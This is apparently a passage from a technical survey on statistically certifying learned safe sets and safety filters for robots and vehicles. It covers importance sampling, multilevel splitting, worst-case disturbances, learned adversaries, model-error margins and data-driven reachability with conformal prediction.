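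An unsuccessful directed search is informative only if the tester knows how well it covered the space. One measure of coverage is *dispersion*, the radius of the largest ball that contains no tested point. In a nine-dimensional unit cube, a million tested states leave a dispersion of at least 0.19, however they are placed. That is large enough to hide the ball of failures described at the start of this section. Only a far denser search, combined with a limit on how fast J changes, would amount to a proof.

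Some tools estimate the violating volume from a model fitted during the search. Part-X, the only tool in the competition to do this, divides the input space into regions and fits Gaussian processes in each. The resulting 95% intervals can be badly wrong. For the requirement that second gear stays engaged for 2.5 seconds, Part-X found violations in all ten attempts but gave an interval of 0 to 0 for their volume. Random search needed 74 simulations on average to find a violation, so the true share of the input space is around 1%. Khandait and colleagues chose not to analyse the intervals in depth.

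### Why found failures don't belong in the binomial bound

The binomial bound assumes independent draws from one distribution. A directed search breaks this assumption because it chooses each state based on earlier results. If 50 out of 1,000 rollouts in a search fail, the set's failure rate may still be one in a million, because the search may have spent most of its time next to a single bad region. If all 1,000 pass, they may have started from nearly the same place, in which case they are hardly better evidence than one rollout.

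Adding failures from a search to the failure count k of a random sample makes the bound looser than necessary but still valid. Adding successful rollouts from a search to the sample size N can make the bound false.

### Importance sampling

A search can still help to estimate a failure rate if the tester uses its results to decide where to draw random states. Let s(x) be the density for which the tester wants the failure rate, such as the uniform density on the claimed set, and let g(x) be a density that favours the suspected failures. The tester draws N states from g, simulates them, and gives each the weight w(x) = s(x)/g(x). The estimate is

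p̂ = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) · [1 if J(xᵢ) ≤ 0, otherwise 0].

Its average over samples is the true rate p, because the weight cancels g:

∫ over F of (s(x)/g(x)) · g(x) dx = ∫ over F of s(x) dx = p,

where F is the set of claimed states from which π̃ fails. The best possible g draws only from F, in proportion to s, and would give p exactly from a single rollout. But its weights are all equal to p, so the tester would need to know the answer in advance.

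The tester needs a safeguard against failures outside the suspected region. If g were zero there, the estimate would miss them completely, and if g were tiny, one such failure would have an enormous weight. A *defensive mixture* draws a share a of the states from the suspected region and the rest from s, so no weight exceeds 1/(1 − a). For a learned policy, Corso and colleagues suggest locating the suspected region by testing earlier versions from training, which fail more often than the final one and in related ways.

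Suppose a search has found a region R that fills 10⁻⁴ of the claimed set. The policy fails from 1% of R and, as far as anyone knows, from nowhere else, so p is 10⁻⁶. The tester draws half of the states uniformly from R and half from the whole claimed set:

1. Inside R, the density is g = ½ · 10⁴ · s + ½ · s = 5,000.5 s, so each state has a weight of about 0.0002. Outside R, the weight is 2.
2. Of 75,683 rollouts, about 378 fail on average.
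3. The estimate is then 378 × 0.0002 / 75,683, or 10⁻⁶, with a relative error of about 5%.

Uniform sampling would need 378 million rollouts to produce as many failures.

Suppose the search missed a second failure region, also of size 10⁻⁶, outside R. About 96% of samples contain no state from this second region. The estimate then stays near 10⁻⁶, half the true rate, and still appears accurate to 5%. In most of the remaining samples, a single failure of weight 2 raises the estimate to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, nearly 14 times the true rate. The estimates average to the true rate, even though almost every sample gives a wrong one. Corso and colleagues mention large weights as a sign of a poor choice of g, but in 96% of the samples every failure has a small weight.

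A confidence bound has to allow for such a region. The binomial formula no longer applies, since failures count for different amounts. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use an *empirical Bernstein* bound instead. With confidence 1 − β, the failure rate is at most

ε = p̂ + √( 2 v ln(2/β) / N ) + 7 W ln(2/β) / ( 3(N − 1) ),

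where v is the sample variance of the weighted results and W is the largest possible weight. If the draws target the failures well, v is small and the middle term almost vanishes. The last term doesn't depend on what the search found.

In the example, W is 2, and at β = 10⁻¹⁶ the last term alone is 2.3 × 10⁻³. A uniform sample of the same size without failures gives a bound of 4.9 × 10⁻⁴, almost five times tighter. Importance sampling measures the failures in R accurately, but only the draws outside R provide information about failures elsewhere, and there are fewer of those than in a uniform sample. For these values of W and β, the importance-sampling bound can be tighter than the binomial one only if a uniform sample of the same size would contain roughly 400 failures or more.

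The failure rates in Dietrich and colleagues' experiments are well above this kind of threshold. One experiment uses a quadrotor with 12 state variables that has to stay within a range of heights. A Gaussian process search outlined the region where failures seemed likely, and 15% of the samples came from there. With a million samples and β = 10⁻⁶, importance sampling gave a bound of 0.0138 and the binomial formula gave 0.0143. The true rate, estimated from 100 million samples, was about 0.0137, so a uniform sample of a million would contain about 13,700 failures.

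The other test shows how such a high failure rate can arise. A car must brake to avoid hitting the one in front, and the claimed set is based on braking at 8 m/s². In the simulation, the car brakes at only 3 m/s², and 0.845% of the states in the claimed set lead to a collision. These failures lie in a thin region near the set's boundary. The importance-sampling bound also approached the true rate faster than the binomial bound in this test as the sample grew.

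### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* reaches rare failures through a series of less rare events. For decreasing thresholds c₁ > c₂ > … > c_K = 0,

P(J ≤ 0) = P(J ≤ c₁) · P(J ≤ c₂ | J ≤ c₁) · … · P(J ≤ 0 | J ≤ c_{K−1}).

A probability of 10⁻⁶ becomes a product of six factors of 0.1, each easy to estimate. The usual procedure chooses the thresholds as it goes:

1. Draw N states from the claimed set and simulate them.
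2. Set the next threshold at the score that the lowest tenth of the states fall below, and discard the other states.
3. Copy the survivors until there are N states again.
4. Move each copy by a random walk that keeps its score below the threshold and follows the original distribution there.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the threshold reaches zero. The last factor is the share of states with J ≤ 0.

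With 10,000 states and ten steps per walk, six levels require about 510,000 rollouts. If the walks made the copies fully independent, the relative error would be about 7%. Plain sampling would need around 185 million rollouts for the same accuracy.

In practice, the copies remain correlated with the states they came from, so the error is larger and the binomial bound doesn't apply. The method also depends on J falling gradually towards the failures. Suppose a policy fails in one narrow region because of a local steering error, while rollouts from all the neighbouring states pass with a wide margin. The first threshold then removes those neighbours, and the walks have no path to the failures. A level-by-level estimate can therefore miss the same regions that the search misses.

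### Training on the failures

Counterexamples can help repair a network even when they support no bound. *Counterexample mining* adds them to the training data so that training focuses on the regions where the network is wrong. Jang and Xiao mine counterexamples without rollouts, by searching for points where their network violates the condition r ≥ 0. If this condition held, the learned value would stay below the true one. Evaluating r takes far less computation than running a simulation because r depends only on the network's derivatives and the dynamics.

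Jang and Xiao show that if Ṽ exceeds V by b at some state, the violations of this condition along the learned policy's trajectory from that state add up to at least b. With a one-second horizon, an overestimate of 0.1 requires r to be below zero by an average of at least 0.1 over the whole second, with moments of no violation counted as zero. Every overestimate therefore produces violations that the search can look for, but a violation at one point doesn't make a state false-safe, and a brief one may be harmless.

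The network takes at most six nearby discs as input, so the search only has to cover their positions, their radii and the remaining time, at most 19 numbers in total. In each round, the program scans 4,096 random arrangements, adjusts them with gradient steps that increase the violation, and keeps the 64 worst for later training.

To measure the effect, Jang and Xiao drew 2 million new points that played no part in training:

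| Training | Share of points with r < 0 |
|---|---|
| No mining | 2.16 × 10⁻³ |
| More random training points instead | 1.61 × 10⁻³ |
| Mining | 7.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

The extra random points reduced the violation rate by about 25%, and mining reduced it by about 64%. Both methods added the same number of points, so most of mining's improvement comes from which points it adds. The mining figure is an average over three training runs. The comparison doesn't include collision rates, so it is unclear how much of this improvement carries over to rollouts.

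Mining also helps only within the range it searches. In one scene crowded with discs, the network labelled 784 unsafe grid points as safe, about one in 100,000. At all of them, the program had merged several discs into one larger than any in the training range. The search would not have found these errors because it never tried discs that large, but comparing each query with the training range flags them.

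### Search, repair, then test

Search and random sampling work best in a fixed order:

1. Search the claimed set for counterexamples, with several methods or starting points.
2. Repair the set by retraining the network or raising δ, and search again until further searches find nothing or the budget runs out.
3. Fix the network, the policy and δ.
4. Draw a fresh random sample from the claimed set, simulate every state in it, and compute the binomial bound from all the results.

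The adversarial search can be biased to any degree because the final calculation uses none of its results. If a set fails the final test, it goes back to the first step, and the next test needs new rollouts and its own share of β.

The choice of repair depends on the counterexample. If its learned value is high, shifting the level to exclude it would also exclude many safe states. Retraining can correct the error locally and keep those states, but it may introduce new errors elsewhere, so the search has to start again.

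A counterexample found after the final test doesn't invalidate the bound, which already allows for a small share of failing states. The tester can remove the counterexample by raising δ, without running new rollouts. The smaller set contains no new failures, so if it keeps a share q of the old volume, its failure rate is at most ε/q. For example, when ε = 10⁻³ and the cut removes a tenth of the set, the new bound is about 1.1 × 10⁻³. If the tester retrains the network instead, the policy changes too, so the old rollouts no longer apply.

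## Does the guarantee hold against a worst-case disturbance or a wrong model?

The tests so far assume that the vehicle moves exactly as the simulator predicts, so their bounds don't cover wind, a hostile pilot or an error in the equations of motion. Reachability theory handles all three by adding an opponent to the problem, but a successful rollout then proves much less because it covers only one sequence of the opponent's actions.

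### A game against the disturbance

Let d be the *disturbance*, an input that the controller doesn't choose and that can take any value within stated limits. The dynamics become ẋ = f(x, u, d), and the value function becomes the outcome of a game:

V(x, t) = min over strategies 𝔡 of max over controls u(·) of [ min over times τ from t to T of l(x(τ)) ].

A strategy 𝔡 chooses the disturbance at each moment, knowing the controls up to that moment but not the later ones. If a state has V > 0, the controller can avoid failure from there under any disturbance within the limits. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022) stress in *ISAACS* that one control policy must work against every disturbance. Having a separate control that works for each disturbance isn't enough, because the controller doesn't know which disturbance is coming.

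The variational inequality keeps its form, with

H(x, t) = max over u of min over d of ∇V(x, t) · f(x, u, d).

In Air3D, where a pursuer chases an evader, the disturbance is the pursuer's turn rate. It affects only the difference in heading x₃, so it contributes −ω|∂V/∂x₃| to the Hamiltonian H, where ω is the maximum turn rate. The worst-case pursuer turns at this maximum rate in whichever direction lowers V. We can derive a pursuer's strategy from a learned Ṽ in the same way as we derive the policy π̃.

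### What a successful rollout still proves

Write J(x, d) for the worst margin when π̃ meets the disturbance d, and J_w(x) for the lowest such margin over all allowed disturbances. Then

J_w(x) ≤ V(x) and J_w(x) ≤ J(x, d).

The first inequality holds because π̃ can't do better than the best control, and the second because the tested disturbance may not be the worst one. They don't determine whether J(x, d) is above or below V(x), so J(x, d) > 0 no longer implies that x is safe.

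A quadrotor 0.74 m above the floor is sinking at 1 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². In still air, it stops after one second, 0.24 m above the floor. If a steady downdraught takes away half of its braking, it hits the floor after 0.98 seconds. With a one-second horizon, J is 0.24 in still air but V is −0.01.

A failed rollout still proves that some allowed disturbance defeats π̃ from that state. But an unsafe state can now pass its rollout, so a sample with no failures no longer bounds the unsafe share of the claimed set. This also invalidates the ideal level shift, whose proof uses J ≤ V. Lin and Bansal developed both methods for systems without disturbances and left worst-case disturbances to future work in both papers.

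### Random disturbances

If the tester knows how the disturbance is distributed, each rollout can sample both a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. The binomial bound then applies unchanged to a new rollout whose starting state and disturbances come from the same distributions.

The guarantee describes safety under typical disturbances. Suppose the gusts on the quadrotor change every tenth of a second, and each is equally likely to add or remove 0.5 m/s² of braking. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten gusts, only two cause a crash from 0.74 m. A claimed set made up entirely of such states would show a failure rate of 0.2% under random gusts, although every state in it is unsafe in the worst case. If the gusts changed a hundred times per second, random draws would almost never produce a crash, but a steady downdraught still would.

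The tester can get closer to a statement about every start by trying M gust sequences from each one and counting it as failed if any of them causes a failure. A start from which more than a share η of gust sequences are fatal fails this test with probability at least 1 − (1 − η)ᴹ. If the binomial bound for the test is ε, then at most

ε / (1 − (1 − η)ᴹ)

of the starts are that dangerous. For M = 1,000 and η = 1%, this is almost exactly ε. The quadrotor's state isn't among them, since only 0.2% of its gust sequences are fatal.

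### Learned adversaries

When the disturbance is an opponent, or its distribution is unknown, the tester needs a disturbance closer to the worst case. Hsu and colleagues' ISAACS trains a control policy and a disturbance policy against each other in simulation. A third network, the *critic*, estimates the resulting margin. Training adjusts the control policy to raise this estimate and the disturbance policy to lower it.

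Such training may not converge to the game's solution. *MAGICS* (2024) proves that its version converges locally to an equilibrium where neither side gains from a small change of strategy, but an opponent that plays quite differently may still win. The critic can also overestimate safety. To reduce this error, *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) trains two critics and uses the lower estimate.

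*MADR* adds simulated results to DeepReach's training and takes the controller's and the disturbance's moves from the slope of Ṽ, without training separate policies. For some results it searches for the best control sequence against the learned disturbance, and for others it searches for the worst disturbance against the learned controller. With perfect searches over the whole horizon, the first kind of result could never be below V and the second could never be above it. In practice the searches try 100 sequences in each of ten rounds, so either kind of result can be above or below V.

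In its six-variable pursuit game between small robots, *MADR* measured how much a test's result depends on the opponent. The table gives the number of captures from 100 starting states with true values between 0 and 0.1, so a perfect evader would have escaped every time.

| Evader's policy | DeepReach pursuer | ISAACS pursuer | MADR pursuer | Pursuer from the grid solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
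| Grid solution | 0 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| MADR | 1 | 7 | 17 | 17 |
| ISAACS | 20 | 32 | 55 | 60 |
| DeepReach | 45 | 63 | 58 | 71 |

Numerical errors probably caused the ten captures in the top right corner, since all the starts were close to the boundary of the safe set.

A tester who tried the MADR evader only against the DeepReach pursuer would see one capture and could report a failure rate of at most 4.7% with 95% confidence. That bound is valid for the DeepReach pursuer but does not apply to the pursuer from the grid solution, which caught the same evader 17 times.

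Testing a policy against the opponent it trained with can also be misleading. The ISAACS evader lost 32 times to its own pursuer and 60 times to the grid solution's pursuer. MADR's pursuer did as well as the grid solution's pursuer against two of the four evaders, but a tester can check this only where a grid solution exists.

No such solution is available for a quadrotor with 13 state variables in wind. *MADR* reports that its policy stayed safe in 98.9% of 100,000 trajectories and the ISAACS policy in 86.6%. The worst possible wind might lower either figure.

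A simple change can make a learned adversary stronger. When capture within the one-second horizon is impossible, the slope of Ṽ gives the pursuer little direction. *MADR* therefore tested a variant that stays close to the evader until capture becomes possible. In flights with two real drones, the variant held the evader in the capture zone 26.4% of the time on average, compared with 11.6% for the original pursuer.

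Givens and colleagues found a similar dependence when they tested safety filters on Air6D. Their simple pursuer always turned towards the evader as fast as it could, and their learned adversary followed the gradient of a fixed DeepReach network. All the starting states were safe according to the grid solution.

| Filter | Collisions, simple pursuit | Collisions, learned adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 16.0% |
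| DeepReach | 3.4% | 9.8% |
| ConDR | 2.1% | 7.8% |

The learned adversary nearly tripled the DeepReach filter's collision rate and almost quadrupled ConDR's, but hardly changed the rate without a filter, so it seems to cause collisions mainly by exploiting the filters' errors. Since it only approximates the worst-case pursuer, the rates against that pursuer could be even higher.

A tester can test each starting state against several opponents and count the state as failed if any of them wins. The binomial bound then covers all of those opponents, but a stronger, untested one could still defeat the policy from states that passed.

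### Checks during operation

Hsu and colleagues add a safety check to the learned policy. Before allowing an action, their filter calculates a region that contains every position the vehicle could reach under any allowed disturbance if it took the action and then switched to the learned policy. If this region touches an obstacle, the filter rejects the action and continues with the last plan that passed.

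This check covers every disturbance within the stated limits, regardless of how well the disturbance policy was trained. On a race car model with five state variables, the filter had no violations against the worst-case disturbance from a grid solution, while the learned policy had some when used without the filter. If the check were also applied to starting states before deployment, a successful test would again prove a state safe, because passing implies J_w > 0.

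The price is caution, since the calculated regions include positions that the vehicle can't actually reach. Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gameplay Filters*, report that this kind of filter intervened about five times as often as one based on the exact value function. They replace the region with a single simulated match:

1. Apply the proposed action in the simulator.
2. Continue with the learned safety policy against the learned adversary.
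3. Allow the action if the robot reaches a stable stance without failing first. Otherwise, use the safety policy.

The robot can hold the stable stance indefinitely, which removes the limit of a fixed horizon. One match takes so little computation that the filter can use a full model of a four-legged robot, with 36 state variables. Nguyen and colleagues tested the filter on two real robots by tugging them and sending them over terrain that was not in the simulator.

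The justification for using a single match is that a strategy that beats the worst opponent also beats all others. This is correct, but it requires the opponent that is worst for this policy from this state. If the learned adversary is weaker, winning the match proves only that the robot can beat that adversary.

A filter can also sample several possible trajectories at each step. Nguyen and colleagues describe a filter of this type by Bastani and Li, whose statistical guarantee requires a well-characterised distribution of disturbances.

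### Checking the residual

A test based on the residual does not require simulating an opponent. In the game, the rate r from the subsolution conditions is ∂Ṽ/∂t + H, where H is evaluated at the slope of Ṽ and already includes the minimum over all disturbances.

Givens and colleagues prove that if Ṽ never exceeds the margin l and r is never below −κ, then Ṽ exceeds V by at most κT. Under these assumptions, raising the level δ to κT removes every false-safe state.

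The estimate of κ from 200,000 random points was 0.033 for the ConDR network on Air6D. The shifted unsafe region filled 9.4% of the sampled volume, compared with 7.4% for the true one. A DeepReach network needed a larger shift, and its shifted unsafe region filled 12.9% of the volume.

The estimate holds for 99% of the points, with 99.9% confidence, but the proof requires it to hold for all of them. The remaining 1% could contain large violations, and a trajectory may pass through them. Givens and colleagues therefore don't present the shifted region as a formal certificate.

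### A margin for model errors

The residual also shows how much error in the model a learned set can tolerate. Let Ĥ be the Hamiltonian of the model used in training and H that of the real system. Givens and colleagues assume that

- Ṽ ≤ l everywhere, with equality at time T,
- ∂Ṽ/∂t + Ĥ ≥ m everywhere, and
- |H − Ĥ| ≤ m everywhere, with both Hamiltonians evaluated at the slope of Ṽ.

Then Ṽ never exceeds the real system's V. The proof adds and subtracts Ĥ:

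∂Ṽ/∂t + H = (∂Ṽ/∂t + Ĥ) + (H − Ĥ) ≥ m − m = 0.

The condition Ṽ ≤ l doesn't involve the dynamics. So Ṽ is a subsolution for the real system, and every state with Ṽ > 0 is truly safe.

If Ṽ rises by 1 per metre and the model's velocity is wrong by up to 0.02 m/s, then H and Ĥ differ by at most 0.02, so a margin of m = 0.02 is enough. Over one second, such an error displaces the vehicle by at most 2 cm.

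The theorem's guarantee covers the set but not necessarily the policy. Suppose a car's steering is wired backwards. The car can still turn equally fast in both directions, so H and Ĥ are identical and the safe set is unchanged. But a filter that uses the model steers towards the obstacle. For the guarantee to cover the policy as well, the error in ∇Ṽ · f must be at most m for every control and disturbance. The same proof then shows that while Ṽ is positive, it can't fall along the real trajectory.

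Givens and colleagues tested the margin on Air3D and Air6D by making the pursuer faster by a factor of 1 + M and the evader slower by a factor of 1 − M, while the filter and the learned adversary still used the original speeds. They trained ConDR networks with margins of m = 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. Each network kept roughly its original collision rate until M reached about m, and then collisions increased. The network with m = 0 got worse almost as quickly as DeepReach. The overlap with the true tube fell roughly in proportion to m.

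The result fits the theorem, but the match between M and m depends partly on the units. M is a fraction of the speed v. When the pursuer chases from directly behind, the closing speed rises by 2Mv. In a head-on approach it doesn't change, because the two changes in speed cancel. The trained networks also don't meet the theorem's conditions everywhere. The ConDR networks had r below zero on 1% to 3% of the sampled points, even with the original speeds.

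### Tests on real robots

Lin, Peng and Bansal (*One Filter to Deploy Them All*, 2024) put a calibrated filter on a four-legged robot that detects obstacles with a laser scanner. They model the robot as a car with three state variables and treat everything the model omits, such as slipping feet, as an adversarial disturbance. The filter estimates the size of the disturbance from its own prediction errors over the last few seconds, and the network takes this estimate as an input.

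The game has only three variables, so the researchers could solve it on a grid for each training scene and calibrate the network against V itself, which avoids the problem with rollouts. With ten million points and β = 10⁻¹², the network overestimated V by more than 0.49 m in at most 1% of cases. The researchers chose 0.49 m as the correction; a limit of 0.1% would have required 0.99 m.

The simulations varied the robot's load and the floor's friction, with 100 trials for each of three ordinary controllers. The table shows the percentage of trials that ended in a collision.

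| Filter | Learned agile controller | Sampling-based planner | Planner that ignores obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 28 | 80 |
| Without the disturbance estimate | 35 | 22 | 79 |
| Without the calibration | 19 | 9 | 55 |
| Complete | 9 | 0 | 8 |

Without the disturbance estimate, the filter helped little or not at all with any of the controllers. Calibration also made a large difference, but a filter calibrated for the wrong dynamics would have prevented few collisions.

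On the real robot, five controllers each made ten runs through a course of walls and round obstacles. The researchers then repeated the runs with an oil-soaked sheet on the floor just before the first obstacle.

| Floor | Collisions without a filter | Collisions with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Slippery | 48 of 50 | 9 of 50 |

The filter clearly helps on both floors, but the 18% collision rate on the slippery one is far above the 1% in the calibration. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the first counts runs and the second counts states where the network overestimates V by more than the correction. Lin and colleagues say that the guarantee from their validation scenes doesn't carry over directly to the real world. The causes of failure they list include disturbances larger than the estimate and the delay before the estimate responds to a new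 surface. The robot reached the first obstacle right after the oil, so it had little time to adapt.

Lin and colleagues also ran the robot through narrow corridors. The complete filter was too cautious there, so they switched off the calibration and ignored laser readings outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot. These runs therefore provide no evidence about the calibrated filter.

*MADR*'s tests with two small wheeled robots show that even a grid solution doesn't guarantee success on hardware. The pursuer and evader both used the grid solution and started far apart, from six different positions, and the pursuer caught the evader after 31 seconds on average. The solution covered a three-second horizon and had roughly converged by then. The tests don't separate the effects of the small arena, delays in the robots and numerical errors.

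Hardware runs can also bound the failure rate without any assumption about the simulator, as long as the runs are independent and represent later use. The number of runs limits how low this bound can be. At 95% confidence, one collision in 50 runs gives an upper limit of 9.1% on the failure rate, and a limit of 0.1% would take 2,995 runs without a collision.

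## What if the dynamics are known only from data or camera images?

Every method so far needs equations of motion that the tester can run from any state, millions of times if necessary. Nobody has reliable equations for a robot arm that picks up an open bag of sweets. The tester must then get trajectories from the machine itself or from a simulator they can't inspect. Each trajectory takes time, and some starting states are too dangerous to try.

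A safe set depends on the best possible control, and recordings of one controller provide little information about what others could achieve. With only such data, the question therefore usually becomes which states the system can reach under that controller. The *forward reachable set* contains every state the system can be in at a given time after starting in a given initial set. If the forward reachable sets up to time T never overlap the failure set, the controller avoids failure up to time T from every state in the initial set.

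A tester who knows the failure set can count the trajectories that enter it and apply the binomial bound. Estimating a forward set takes more work, but it is worthwhile when the failure set may change. If at least 95% of trajectories end inside the estimated set, at most 5% can end in any failure set outside it, including an obstacle added later.

### Ellipsoids

Devonport and Arcak (2020), in *Estimating Reachable Sets with Scenario Optimization*, enclose N sampled end states in the smallest set of the form

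{ x : ‖Ax − b‖ ≤ 1 }.

With the usual distance this is an ellipsoid, and with other norms it can be a box. Finding the smallest one is a convex program, so the scenario approach applies. A symmetric n × n matrix A has n(n + 1)/2 free entries and b has n, which gives

N ≥ (1/ε) · e/(e − 1) · ( ln(1/β) + n(n + 1)/2 + n ),

where e is Euler's number. With confidence 1 − β, a new trajectory then ends outside the set with probability at most ε. The sample grows with the square of the number of state variables n. If the axes of the ellipsoid must be parallel to the coordinate axes, only 2n numbers are free, and the sample grows in proportion to n.

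Devonport and Arcak tested this on a simulated leg exoskeleton that helps its user stand up from a chair in 3.5 seconds. The model has six state variables, and the user's weight is known only to within 5%. For ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹, the formula requires 1,510 trajectories, or 1,036 if the estimated set's axes are kept parallel to the coordinate axes. Simulating the 1,510 trajectories took an hour and 16 minutes. At the same ε and β, a system with 27 state variables would need about 13,500 trajectories.

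In a check with 46,052 new samples, ellipsoids fitted at three moments contained between 99.3% and 99.8% of the end states, well above the guaranteed 95%. However, each guarantee covers only one moment, not the times in between, and by the union bound, up to 15% of trajectories could miss at least one of the three ellipsoids. An ellipsoid can also contain a lot of space that the system never visits, and a safe controller fails the test if that space overlaps the failure set.

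### Sets with other shapes

Dietrich, Devonport and Arcak (2024), in *Nonconvex Scenario Optimization for Data-Driven Reachability*, allow sets with bends, holes and separate pieces. Their simpler method divides the space into d cells and keeps each cell that contains at least one sampled end state. If s cells contain samples, the violation rate is, with confidence 1 − β, at most

ε = 1 − ( β / ( d · C(N, s) ) )^(1/(N − s)).

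One sample per occupied cell determines the set, so the number of occupied cells, s, serves as the number of support constraints. For a chaotic oscillator with two variables, 1,000 samples fell into 67 of 400 cells, so ε was 25.1% at β = 10⁻⁹. With 5,000 samples, ε was 7.8%.

The bound is far above the measured miss rate. Dietrich and colleagues checked the set from 1,000 samples against 46,052 new ones, and the measured coverage corresponded to one or two misses. Two misses in that many new samples would give a binomial bound of 0.058% on the miss rate at the same β.

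Their second method adds up bell-shaped radial basis functions and keeps the region where the sum exceeds a threshold. For the oscillator, it lowered ε to 11.8% with 1,000 samples, but took about 7 minutes instead of 1.7 seconds because it includes wait-and-judge's step of removing samples one at a time.

For a quadrotor with six variables, the cell method gave ε = 11.3% with 1,000 samples. This is lower than its ε for the oscillator because the cells were very large, which makes a small ε easy to get. Each axis ran from −100 to 100 in ten steps, so a cell was 20 metres wide in position and 20 radians wide in tilt, which is more than three full turns. The end states fell into only 19 of the million cells, and the resulting set is too coarse to use because it places no useful limit on the tilt.

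Covering all times at once is harder than covering a single moment. In their 2025 paper on the holdout method, Dietrich and colleagues fitted a tube to 1,500 trajectories of a simple two-variable system and tested it on 1,500 more, counting a trajectory as a miss if it left the tube at any moment. The 138 misses give ε = 14.4% at β = 10⁻⁹.

### How far away can the missed states be?

An estimated set can contain 99.99% of the end states and still miss a thin spike that reaches far into the failure set. In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) ask how many samples it takes to rule this out by ensuring that every reachable state lies within a distance r of the estimate and that the estimate extends no more than r beyond the reachable set.

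Let R be the radius of a ball with the same volume as the initial set, and let L limit how quickly neighbouring trajectories separate, so that their distance grows by a factor of at most e^(LT) over the horizon. Liu and colleagues prove that if

N < (1/2ⁿ⁺¹) · ( e^(LT) · R/r )ⁿ · ln( 1/(2β) ),

then for any method that uses N independent end states, there is a system on which it misses the accuracy r with probability above β. The result holds even though they exclude initial sets with thin spikes and require the sampling density to stay above a minimum.

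For LT = 1, r = R/10 and β = 0.05, the limit is about 7.3 million samples with six variables and 4.6 × 10¹³ with twelve. Doubling the horizon multiplies the six-variable limit by about 400. The proof covers only independent samples, so a directed search might do better. In experiments with a simulated robot arm, choosing the starting states adversarially reduced the error, but accuracy still fell as the number of variables grew.

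### A learned model with a margin for its errors

Another approach is to learn a model from the trajectories, analyse the model, and allow for its errors. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025), in *PCA-DDReach*, do this in four steps:

1. Train small neural networks to predict the trajectory from the initial state. Each network covers its own stretch of time, so errors don't build up from step to step.
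2. Use a verification tool to calculate a set that contains every prediction the networks can make from the initial set.
3. Compare the predictions with fresh trajectories, and use conformal prediction to find a box that contains the errors of a new trajectory with the required probability.
4. Enlarge the set from step 2 by this box.

The conformal score is the largest scaled error over all variables and all time steps, so a single threshold covers the whole trajectory. The errors of different variables often rise and fall together, which makes the cloud of errors long and slanted, so a box with sides parallel to the axes includes unnecessary empty space. Hashemi and colleagues therefore centre the box on the average error and rotate it to align with the cloud's main directions, which they find by principal component analysis.

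| System | Guaranteed coverage | Training trajectories | Calibration trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, 12 variables, first task | 99.99% | 42,000 | 20,000 |
| Quadcopter, 12 variables, second task | 99.99% | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Car powertrain, 27 variables | 95% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The 99.99% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. With 20,000 scores in a set, the formula sets the threshold at the highest score, and the true coverage falls below 99.99% for (1 − 10⁻⁴)²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 13.5%, of sets. If the coverage may fall short for at most a fraction β = 10⁻⁹ of sets, the same data support a coverage of 99.90%.

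All these trajectories came from simulators with added noise. For the powertrain, Hashemi and colleagues allow for a difference between simulator and reality. If the score distributions differ by at most τ in total variation, they only need to add τ to the required coverage when choosing the threshold. With τ = 4%, a 95% guarantee uses roughly the 99% quantile. A 99.99% guarantee requires τ below 0.01%, so the simulator has to be almost perfect. Simulated data can't establish τ, so the tester needs recordings from the real system.

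### Learning a policy together with its guarantee

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, learn a one-step model of an unknown system and train a control policy on it. They apply the model repeatedly to predict each later state, and use 1,000 calibration trajectories to put an error margin around every prediction. The margins should contain a whole trajectory with probability 1 − α = 0.9. They then draw 2,000 new starting states and count the share v for which no predicted region touches an unsafe state. Their theorem gives the probability of a safe run as at least

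( v − √( ln(2/β) / (2N) ) ) · (1 − α) · (1 − β).

With N = 2,000 and β = 0.05, this cannot exceed 82.9%, even if all 2,000 starts pass.

The theorem also assumes that the 90% coverage holds at every fixed starting state, but conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage. A union bound avoids this problem, because a run can fail only if its predicted regions touch an unsafe state or the real trajectory leaves those regions. If all 2,000 starts pass, the probability that the predicted regions touch an unsafe state is at most 0.15%, with 95% confidence. One of the two versions that Ma and colleagues test keeps 900 trajectories for the final calibration, which limits the probability that the real trajectory leaves the regions to 11.7%, also with 95% confidence. Together, these bounds imply that at least 88% of runs are safe, with 90% confidence. This guarantee is valid and higher than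 the theorem's maximum.

Almost all of the remaining 12% comes from the choice of α. If the tester ran the finished policy 2,000 times on the real system without a failure, the binomial bound would be 99.85% at 95% confidence. The predicted regions are more useful during training, when the program can adjust the policy until the regions no longer touch unsafe states.

Ma and colleagues tested seven control tasks with up to 72 state variables. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, their policy's guaranteed safety stayed high for at least 50 steps, while none of the five comparison methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. In two drone tasks, two comparison methods also had guarantees that lasted many steps, but only because their drones stayed almost in place, which earned them hardly any reward.

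### When sensors don't measure the whole state

In some systems the equations are known but the current state isn't. In *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, Jahanshahi and Chen (2026) consider a vehicle whose state consists of two position and two velocity variables. The vehicle measures only its position, with an error of up to 0.1 in each direction, and an *estimator* uses these measurements and the known controls to calculate an estimate x̂ of the full state.

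The score for each calibration run is the largest distance between x and x̂ at any sampling time. With 500 runs and α = 0.05, the conformal threshold was 0.0742. The method replaces the margin l(x̂) with the lowest margin of any state within the error radius of x̂, which in effect enlarges every obstacle. It then solves the reachability problem for x̂ instead of x and treats the estimator's corrections as a disturbance. By the theorem, the true state avoids the obstacles for the whole horizon (five seconds in this example) with probability at least 95%.

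The calibration runs must include the true state, so they need better sensors than the vehicle will have in use. They must also come from the complete system with its filter on. The filter depends on the error radius, and the errors may depend on how the filter steers, so Jahanshahi and Chen repeat the calibration until the radius stops changing. In their example, the control affects x and x̂ equally, so it cancels out of the error.

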